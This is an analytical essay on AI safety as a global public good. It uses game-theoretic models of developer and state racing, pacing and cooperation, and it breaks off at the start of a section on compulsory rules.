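# Cooperation on advanced AI as a public good: how self-interest and enforced rules might combine

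## What kind of public good safe AI development is

Safe development of advanced AI means building systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, without a catastrophe along the way from an accident, a system that people can no longer control, or deliberate misuse. Everyone benefits if no catastrophe happens, including the companies and countries that did nothing to prevent it. But testing, security, safety research and postponed releases take money and time from those who undertake them, so each company and country has some reason to wait for others to go first.

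Some people think the long-term interest of developers and governments is enough to make them cooperate. Others think only compulsory rules with penalties will work. A third group wants both, and a fourth thinks nobody should coordinate AI development at all. How plausible each view looks depends a lot on what kind of public good safety is. Economists have studied the same question for decades in the cases of armies, fisheries, epidemics and the climate.

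### The terms

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can shut others out of it. Whiteside (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, repeats the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light reaches every passing ship whether or not the owner paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives international examples of public goods and of goods that lack one or both properties. An oil reserve is a private good because it is rival and excludable. A satellite network is a "club" good, which is excludable but non-rival, and ocean fish stocks are a "common" good, which is rival but non-excludable. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are public goods.

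Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it, and it requires no ill will. A developer that skips a precaution may sincerely want the world to be safe and still correctly judge that it would lose more than it gained by taking the precaution.

Enlightened self-interest is an actor's concern for its own long-term advantage, taking into account how others will respond. A company acts from enlightened self-interest if it publishes its safety findings because it expects its rivals to publish theirs in return, but not if it publishes out of concern for humanity, though the two look the same from outside. A sanction is any penalty that others impose on an actor for breaking a rule or a promise, from mild ones such as lost standing among peers to severe ones such as a fine, a forced halt or a trade restriction. By this definition, a promise can be enforced without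 a government.

### A few companies, and the states above them

The actors who take or skip the precautions are mainly the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There are few of them, which should help, since small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. But almost everyone alive benefits from their precautions, and developers cannot charge all of those people. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a market failure in which the benefits of safety spread beyond the company that pays for it, while the company bears the costs. Developers can race, which means developing capabilities at full speed, or they can pace themselves, which means holding capabilities back to what safety work can support. Competition pushes them to race, because a developer that paces itself alone may lose to its rivals.

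States can coerce the companies. In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that governments tax people to pay for public goods and order industries to cut pollution, usually without compensation. No higher authority can do the same to states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its own terms must make it in each state's interest to join and comply.

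So the same precaution can be compulsory within a country but optional between countries. Developers can then move their work to wherever the rules are lighter, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight. States also face a free-rider problem of their own, because a government may hesitate to spend on safety if it fears that a rival is putting the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. In principle, a country outside the rivalry could promote safety, but the countries with the most advanced AI are the ones competing.

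The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors with so much at stake that they will supply a public good whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might be in that position on AI safety, and might set and enforce standards out of self-interest. They add that great powers acting alone could also intensify the AI race.

### The Venice statement, and what exactly the good is

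Scientists have directly urged governments to treat safe AI development as a public good. In September 2024, leading AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice for three days to discuss how to enforce the "red lines" for AI development set at an earlier meeting in Beijing. Both meetings were part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Venice participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

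IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to prevent this does not yet exist. Because the risks are global, it argues, states should recognise safety as a global public good and govern the risks globally. IDAIS's Oxford statement (2023) had already called safety a global public good, mainly to argue for public and private investment in safety and for sharing the results.

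The Venice participants went further on institutions, proposing agreements on emergency preparedness under which national authorities would register models, report incidents and agree in advance on tripwires. Developers would have to make a high-confidence safety case before deploying any model above a set capability level, and independent auditors would check it. International funds would pay for verification research so that states could test the claims of developers and eventually of each other. The statement appeals mostly to common interest, but it also includes a sanction by which states could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards.

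People who call safe AI development a public good do not agree on what the good is. Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents from 2024. In their reading, the Venice group meant safety protocols and verification methods, while the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed, concerned scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai treated the capacity to govern AI as the good, and a United Nations advisory body included several layers, down to infrastructure for development. To resolve this, Blomquist and colleagues propose separating the good from the tools that help to provide it. The absence of catastrophe is non-rival and non-excludable whatever anyone does, but a testing tool, a trained inspector or a data centre may be both rival and excludable.

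### Barrett's five types

Incentives differ a lot even among true public goods. Disease eradication fails if one country fails to eliminate the disease, while a single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the supply. His 2006 chapter has three such categories and treats restraint and common standards alongside them, as different kinds of incentive problem. His book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) lists all five as types in a table, which AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced in an essay. The last column of the table below places parts of AI safety in his scheme.

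| Type | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Hard to enforce? | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes | The overall amount of testing and safety work |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination alone suffices | The least careful developer |
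| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Asteroid defence, new knowledge | Not normally | Published safety research |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining | Non-use of nuclear weapons, test bans | Yes | Holding back speed |
| Coordination | Everyone doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, for oil tankers | No, once enough take part | Shared formats and definitions |

Published safety research is the easy case, because once one laboratory finds a good method and publishes it, every other laboratory can use it. Barrett argues that such a good will appear without any agreement if at least one actor gains more from it than its whole cost. The polio vaccines met this condition. The United States stood to gain enough from them to justify the research, which an American charity funded, and the rest of the world then used them. Blomquist and colleagues put advances in robustness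 and in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) in this category. AI Impacts did the same for the problems of giving a superintelligent system the right values and keeping it under control. It expected governments to make a substantial attempt at both as long as they were not racing, which is a large condition. A published method also protects nobody until developers use it. If using it slows training or weakens the product, getting developers to apply it is a different problem from discovering it.

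Safe AI development resembles disease eradication in that the least careful participant can put everyone at risk. Blomquist and colleagues argue that unsafe development in any one place could create risks for all, and conclude that every jurisdiction needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring. Smallpox eradication shows that such a weakest-link good can be achieved. By the figures in Barrett's chapter, it cost about $100 million more than continued control would have, and brought benefits of about $1.35 billion every year. But it nearly failed. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* notes that smallpox would still exist if health workers had not isolated that one patient and vaccinated the people around him. Somalia had a functioning government at the time, which it lost in 1991.

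Restraint on speed is much closer to arms control. AI Impacts applied the category mainly to a different problem, the temptation for a government that develops superintelligence to keep the benefits for its own country or political allies. But it also warned that if other countries expect the winner to take everything, they will race and drop safety measures to go faster. As a remedy, it suggested treaties and norms like the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 through several wars in which a nuclear power had a military reason to break it. AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead the development of AI. Companies have led it instead, so most of those who must show restraint have a government over them.

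Standards are a coordination good only when they are easy to follow. Pilots want to speak the language that other pilots speak, so aviation needs someone to choose the language and very little policing afterwards. A common format for reporting AI incidents might work like that. A standard that requires three months of testing before each release would not, because a developer gains if its rivals follow the standard and it doesn't. Blomquist and colleagues seem to have burdensome standards in mind when they class safety assessment standards under total effort, next to the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals, which looks right. However, they do not use Barrett's categories of coordination and mutual restraint. Omitting restraint is awkward because the sharpest dispute in this area is about how fast AI development should go.

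### Where the label fits badly

A frontier model is itself something like a club good rather than a public good, because it is excludable and more or less non-rival, at least while there is spare computing capacity. Its developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its own servers, sells access, and can close a customer's account. Exclusion ends only if the developer chooses to release the weights openly. Governments can exclude too, and Blomquist and colleagues cite American moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad. The incentives are therefore lopsided, because whoever builds a more capable model keeps a large part of the gain while everyone shares the added risk.

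Safety work is also only partly a public good. Computing power, funding and specialists are rival and excludable, and patents or trade secrets can restrict access to the tools. A deeper difficulty is that the same research often advances both safety and capability. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which can improve oversight but can also help to build more powerful and riskier systems. Some safety work, such as incident procedures, audits and shutdown mechanisms, can be cleanly separated from capability work, but alignment research and methods for overseeing very capable systems mostly cannot. A government willing to share the first kind with a rival may refuse to share the second, and companies can present ordinary capability research as safety research.

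Calling safe AI development a public good may do some harm. If safety belongs to everyone, the few companies and states that could do the most about it may feel less responsible, and a company that must share its discoveries has less reason to fund the research. Developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to catching up, much as they saw limits on emissions.

What counts as a good is also disputed. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) complained that Barrett stretched the concept too far, for example to a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning. For Anomaly, the framework is appealing because it deals with outcomes that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and it loses that appeal when it includes outcomes that are desirable only according to some moral theory. Avoiding a catastrophe easily passes this test, but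 slowing development may not, because someone who thinks the danger is small, or who is waiting for a medicine that AI might help to find, will count delay as a loss. The claim that slower development is a public good therefore depends on a judgement about how large the risk is, and people who oppose all coordination tend to reject that judgement.

### Six developers and one precaution

To illustrate the incentive problem, suppose six developers can each take a precaution, such as a long round of outside testing before release, at a cost of 2.5 to the developer that takes it. Each precaution makes the world somewhat safer, which is worth 1 to each of the six, including the developer that took it.

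A developer that takes the precaution alone loses 2.5 and gains 1, for a net loss of 1.5. If all six take it, each gains 6 and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 3.5. If nobody does, everyone gets 0. A developer whose five rivals all take the precaution gets 3.5 if it joins them and 5 if it doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by 1.5 if it skips the precaution, whatever the others do, yet all six would be better off if everyone took it than if nobody did. Its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone, is the one in which nobody takes the precaution.

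We can change one assumption so that the precautions are worth 6 to each developer if all six take them and nothing otherwise, perhaps because a single careless developer is enough to cause the disaster. The cost is still 2.5, so each developer again gains 3.5 if all are careful. If one is careless, the other five each lose 2.5 and the careless one gets 0.

| Rivals taking the precaution | Adds up: take it | Adds up: skip it | All or nothing: take it | All or nothing: skip it |
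|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing version is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each party wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will. Leaving aside randomized strategies, the game has two equilibria, one in which everyone takes the precaution and one in which nobody does. In either case, no one gains by switching alone.

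Let *p* be one developer's estimate of the probability that all five rivals comply. Taking the precaution brings 6*p* − 2.5 on average and skipping it brings 0, so the developer complies only if *p* is at least 2.5/6, or about 42%. This requires much higher confidence in each rival. If the five decide independently and each complies with probability *q*, then *p* is *q* to the fifth power, and *q* has to be at least about 84%. At 80%, the chance that all five comply is only 33%. With eleven developers instead of six, and the same payoffs, *q* would have to be at least about 92%.

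This calculation depends heavily on the developers deciding independently. If their decisions are tied together, so that they all comply or all refuse, 42% is enough. A public agreement that takes effect only when all six have signed would therefore help, even without a penalty. It would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that is certain its rivals will comply still gains 1.5 by skipping. In that case something has to change the payoffs, whether a penalty or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

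The two games can be hard to tell apart. Barrett makes this point about disease eradication, which requires every country to take part. Eradication is a coordination game if eliminating the disease at home is in a country's interest once all the others have done so. If it is not in the country's interest even then, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett judged that coordination should have been enough for smallpox, though some poor countries also needed money to do their part.

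The six developers can shift from one game to the other in the same way. Suppose that five careful developers already provide a benefit of 4 out of the full 6. The sixth will then skip the precaution, because it would pay 2.5 for an improvement worth 2. Universal care remains an equilibrium only while the benefit from five careful developers is less than 3.5. The same shift happens if carelessness brings some other gain, for instance if a developer that alone skips testing reaches the market first and wins business worth more than 3.5.

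So at least two factual questions are crucial: how much damage one careless developer can do when the others are careful, and how much it can gain by being careless. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a review he wrote with Seth Baum, similarly distinguishes coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, in which they diverge. He thinks AI involves both, and that no single remedy works for every case. The dispute between people who rely on long-term interest and people who want penalties is partly about which game the developers are playing. The gain from everyone cooperating does not settle the dispute, because it is 3.5 in both games.

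## The case that self-interest is enough

The six developers in the prisoner's dilemma all skip the precaution because they meet only once. Real developers release models several times a year, study each other's releases and expect to compete again next year. A company that will face the same rivals again has something to lose by exploiting them today, so long-term self-interest gives it a reason to cooperate.

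### When the game repeats

Suppose the six developers play the same game repeatedly, and each round has a probability *δ* of being followed by another. Each developer takes the precaution until anyone skips it, then never takes it again. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. A developer that skips earns 5 instead of 3.5, a gain of 1.5, but only once. In every later round it gets 0 instead of 3.5, and the expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Skipping is therefore worthwhile only if *δ* is below 30%. If *δ* is higher, six entirely selfish developers can keep each other careful without a regulator or fines.

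The threat weakens if cheating takes time to notice. If the others find out only after three rounds, the cheat collects its extra 1.5 three times before anyone reacts, and *δ* has to be at least 67%.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this kind of reasoning famous with two computer tournaments, in which programs played a two-player prisoner's dilemma against each other. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* reports that each match in the first tournament lasted 200 moves. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its victim got 0. Tit for tat, a program submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod reports that it also won a second, larger tournament, whose entrants all knew the first one's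 results. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation if the chance of another move is at least 1/2. Tit for tat punishes defection more mildly, so the chance must be at least 2/3.

A tournament result depends on which programs enter, so the general lesson rests more on the mathematics. Axelrod (1992) wrote in *Citation Classic Commentary* that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and last among egoists without a central authority if the "shadow of the future" is long enough. He had come to the subject because he was worried about nuclear war, where there was also no central authority.

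A broader result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest the others could force on it. Universal care can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can many worse outcomes, and universal carelessness is always an equilibrium of the repeated dilemma. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible among selfish players, but it doesn't show that they will cooperate.

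Cooperation through repeated play depends on having no known last round. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can retaliate after it, so everyone skips the precaution in that round. The threat of retaliation then can't deter anyone in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Repeated play is therefore a good reason for optimism about AI if developers will go on competing for decades, but a poor one if they expect somebody to win outright in three years.

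### What makes developers likelier to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies while they were at OpenAI. They reduced the problem to two companies that either develop responsibly or cut corners. Let a company's payoff be *a* if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. If it thinks the other will be responsible with probability *p*, it should be responsible too when

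*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five factors therefore make cooperation more likely. Askell and her co-authors call them high trust (a larger *p*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (a less harmful *b*), low advantage (a smaller *c*) and shared downside (a smaller *d*).

In the all-or-nothing game of the previous section, *a* is 3.5, *b* is −2.5, and *c* and *d* are both 0, so the inequality gives the same 42% threshold as before. If sharing testing tools cut the cost of the precaution from 2.5 to 1.5, the threshold would fall to 25%. So collaboration on engineering, which Askell and colleagues recommend, can reduce how much developers need to trust each other before they cooperate. It helps less in the prisoner's dilemma, where *c* is larger than *a* and *d* is larger than *b*, unless the prospect of retaliation lowers the gain from cheating.

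Askell and her co-authors give several reasons to think companies' incentives are better than the simplest game suggests. Customers pay less for unsafe products, and accidents damage a company's reputation. Being first may also be worth less than it seems, since a later entrant can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes. The race may never end, in which case the companies will have to keep dealing with one another. The analysis also deliberately assumes that companies care only about profit, although most of the people who run them and work for them do not want to hurt anyone.

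Trust can also build on itself. A company that visibly relies on a rival gives the rival a reason to rely on it in return. Distrust can build the same way, so without some forgiveness, one misread action could start a permanent cycle.

But some of the self-interest in this account depends on the law. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, and their best explanation is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety. A company that tests its product to avoid a lawsuit is following its own interest, but it has that interest only because courts can hold it liable.

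They also doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI. Buyers often cannot tell how safe a system is, and many victims of a failure would not be customers. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a thousand times worse. If progress is very fast, responsible development may also be more like a single-round game than a repeated one.

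### Two firms and a disaster that ends both

In the repeated dilemma, the threat of a rival's retaliation deters cheating. With dangerous AI, the risk of disaster may also deter it, since a disaster could destroy the company that caused it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, opens with the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh work out when self-interest is enough for two profit-maximising firms to slow down without any government making them.

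Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, full racing, and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. The level of capability that safety work can support rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below that level. Above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a probability of disaster per unit of time, which either stays constant or rises as the frontier gets further above that level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

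A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*. If two tied firms pace, they move at speed *g* and run no risk. If they race, their capability moves ahead of safety by 1 − *g* per unit of time, and the hazard may keep rising. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the hazard's path in one number, the effective hazard *λ*. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from a tied start at the safety level worth as much as it is under the actual path.

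This allows a direct comparison. In multiples of each firm's current profit flow, the two joint policies are worth

- pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))
- racing: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3, *g* is 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Joint pacing is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. These parameters illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for the AI industry.

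Two cutoffs determine what the firms can be expected to do. The lower one, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pace, which is 0.5 in the example. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, the firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival races either way. It is larger, at 1 in the example, because a firm that slows down alone loses its own growth and still suffers from its rival's.

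| Effective hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.370 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | Either |
| 1.3 | 0.40 | 0.303 | Pacing only |

At 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, and pacing is stable once it starts. The grim trigger can again sustain it, with both firms pacing until one speeds up and racing forever afterwards. A firm that breaks away then gets 0.345, the value of a joint race, instead of 0.40. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, this threat is credible and supports permanent pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The result holds for a much wider class of profit functions than the one in the example. It is probably the best formal argument that firms could restrain themselves out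 of self-interest.

However, racing is also stable at 0.9. If a firm slows down while tied with a racing rival, the risk does not fall, because the frontier still moves at the rival's speed. Only a firm in the lead can reduce the risk by slowing down, and only until its rival catches up. In the paper's example, a firm starts at the safety level with a lead of 0.1, paces until its rival draws level, and then resumes racing. This earns it 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing throughout, and that small difference is enough to make it race.

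Above the upper cutoff, the firms no longer need to trust each other to escape racing. The danger is so great that a leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows, so universal racing cannot be an equilibrium. If frontier AI is in this region, self-interest is enough, at least within the model.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the safety level, and *α* and *β* are unchanged, the firms only race when the rate of safety progress, *g*, is below 0.1. Either outcome is possible between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is possible above 0.55. Safety research would then reduce danger directly and also reduce what firms give up by pacing. But if the hazard instead rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the safety level, racing can remain an equilibrium even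 when safety advances at almost the firms' top speed.

Self-interested restraint also depends on how far ahead of safety the firms already are. Even under strategies designed to produce pacing, a leader far above the safety level keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth while the danger remained. Restraint is therefore easiest to start early, when it may look least necessary.

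### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a burst of progress only months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other can react. The other firm may then race too, but the first keeps its lead and the extra profit until a disaster occurs.

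With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, cheating is worth about 0.377 if the lag is 0.25, which is less than the 0.40 from pacing. If the lag is 1, cheating is worth about 0.410, and pacing collapses. The break-even lag is about 0.61. The units of time are arbitrary, but at the break-even lag, secret racing has raised the cheat's profit to about 1.8 times what it would have been under pacing.

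The lag affects whether pacing is possible only if the hazard is in the middle range. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would not pace even if they could see everything. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag, because a firm would not want to race ahead of a pacing rival even in secret. Racing together is also an equilibrium at any lag and any hazard, because Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this variant. They also assume that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its release. This leaves out accidents with internal models, which could make secrecy worse than these figures suggest.

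In the middle range, a firm may profit from giving up its secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that it could let in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to its internal models and practices. The firm would accept this because it wants its rivals to believe that it is pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh had studied a harsher race in July, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Hassabis thought he would. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In this earlier model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

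If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point the hazard exceeds the proportional gain in profit from further progress, and a firm racing alone would choose to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at that point, its rival will stop too, so neither goes further. The argument extends to more than two firms, with each expecting the others to stop one after another.

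This logic can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, but in the paper's main example the delay has to be very long. If both firms stop, each has a future worth 10 times its current profit flow, while racing until the disaster is worth only about 1.2 times that flow. Stopping is therefore worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival will follow in time. Endless racing becomes self-sustaining only if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn of its rival's stop, whereas disaster would arrive after an average of 1 unit of racing.

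Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms think a rival is very unlikely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they think it somewhat more likely, they could both stop immediately or race endlessly. If the probability is higher still, an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely. In the same example, with an average detection delay of 2 units, the thresholds between these cases are about 9% and 17%. They are this low because the firms have so much to gain by surviving.

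More transparency does not always help in this model. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until the other has visibly stopped. At a trust level of about 8%, speeding up the news initially eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop together, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is much faster.

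### Rival states and the cost of losing control

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest, even though governments might seem less likely than companies to restrain themselves because they compete for security as well as money. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint that had not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a prohibition.

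In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both lose *C* in a catastrophe, when nobody can control the resulting system. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older race model, the harm from catastrophe could not exceed the value of winning, but here *C* can be any size. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

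The 15% figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was often around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on a similar scale. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

Four situations can arise, depending mainly on *C* and on how far ahead one state is.

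| Situation | Stable outcome | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Losing control looks extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | The cost is high, but each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | One state has a clear lead and the cost is moderate |
| Preemption | Both race | The states are close and the cost looks low |

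Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1), and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. By the paper's formulas, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state, while racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6. But if the other state is already racing, pausing is better only if *C* is above 8.9, because the racer will probably win and expose both states to the 15% risk anyway.

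When the cost is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game. At a cost of 5, for example, a joint race has an expected value of about −0.33, so both would prefer no race. But a state that paused alone would get −0.43, so neither stops.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence also lowers them, because a sprint is then less certain to win. A clear lead has mixed effects. For example, with a capability gap of 0.2 and *W* at 1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* exceeds 3.6. Above that, both pause. If the rivals were equal, *C* would have to be more than twice as high to rule out a race.

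Governments will act on how harmful they think losing control of AI would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm has been rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. In one poll, 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the American government. This is good evidence that people became more worried, but weaker evidence about what governments would do. None of it shows that a government considers avoiding loss of control several times as valuable as winning the race to advanced AI, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

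The model's "moratorium" is closer to slow development with perfect safety than to a prohibition, because two states that pause still compete for superintelligence and one of them eventually wins safely. Pausing would be less attractive to a state that expected a real halt to keep it from ever winning. The thresholds also depend on the assumed risk, because in this model racing gives a smaller boost in speed when it is less dangerous. At a 5% risk instead of 15%, the thresholds for equal states with *W* at 1 become about 2.9 and 5.2.

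### What the models leave out

In the middle range of both models, self-interest supports restraint and racing equally well. Each actor's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and profit does not determine those expectations. Public statements such as those by Hassabis and Amodei may help by suggesting to each company that its rivals would also prefer to slow down, but a company that meant to keep racing would have good reason to say the same. To move from one equilibrium to the other, the actors need a credible way to change speed together.

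There are also more than two players in reality. The July argument about stopping works for several firms if they can all see each other, but Fudenberg and Koh prove their September results on pacing only for two. With six developers, one might refuse to pace, or a seventh might enter while the others do. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational.

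I think the most serious omission in the September model is that it shows when firms would wait for safety to improve, but not who would improve it. In the model, safety advances by itself, without anyone paying for it, and the firms cannot speed it up. Yet the developers in the previous section were tempted to free ride on each other's spending on safety work. If each left the research to the others, *g* would fall and both cutoffs would rise.

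The model also leaves out harm to outsiders, so the only loss firms count in a disaster is their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account, so in this respect the model is too pessimistic about firms that do. But it also shows that a purely commercial agreement might achieve little. At an effective hazard of 0.4, joint racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and joint pacing 0.40, so even firms with complete trust in each other and perfect monitoring would agree to race, whatever the danger to everyone else.

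Finally, all of this depends on the actors judging the danger correctly. If the true effective hazard is 0.9 but both firms believe it is 0.4, they will race, and neither will see any reason to negotiate. They will also race if only one of them makes this mistake. The other may know that the hazard is 0.9, but its best response to a rival that will race regardless is to race too. Askell and colleagues likewise warned in 2019 that an overconfident company cuts corners without meaning any harm, and that its more cautious rivals, expecting this, lose much of their reason to hold back.

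## The case for compulsory rules with penalties

People who favour compulsory rules consider it unrealistic to expect every developer to judge the danger correctly and trust its rivals to hold back. The standard version of their argument comes from two 1960s works that are not about AI.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that a large group will usually fail to pursue its members' common interest, even when every member knows what it is. Each member pays the whole cost of its own contribution and gets only a small share of the benefit. Large groups therefore need coercion, or a reward that only contributors get, which is why governments tax people instead of asking for donations. Olson was more hopeful about small groups, but although there are few frontier developers, their precautions protect a very large group. If the precaution in the six-developer example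 is also worth 600 to everyone else, the developer that pays 2.5 for it still gets only 1.

The biologist Garrett Hardin reached a similar conclusion in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets the full value of the cow, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail because they put people who heed them at a disadvantage. An AI company that delays a release out of conscience may lose customers and staff in the same way. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules such as taxes, which people accept because everyone else has to pay too.

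The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later described many pastures and fisheries that their users had kept from ruin without a government in charge. These users relied mostly on their own rules, monitoring and penalties, so her cases are stronger evidence against the need for a government than against the need for enforcement.

### A race in which caution costs the lead

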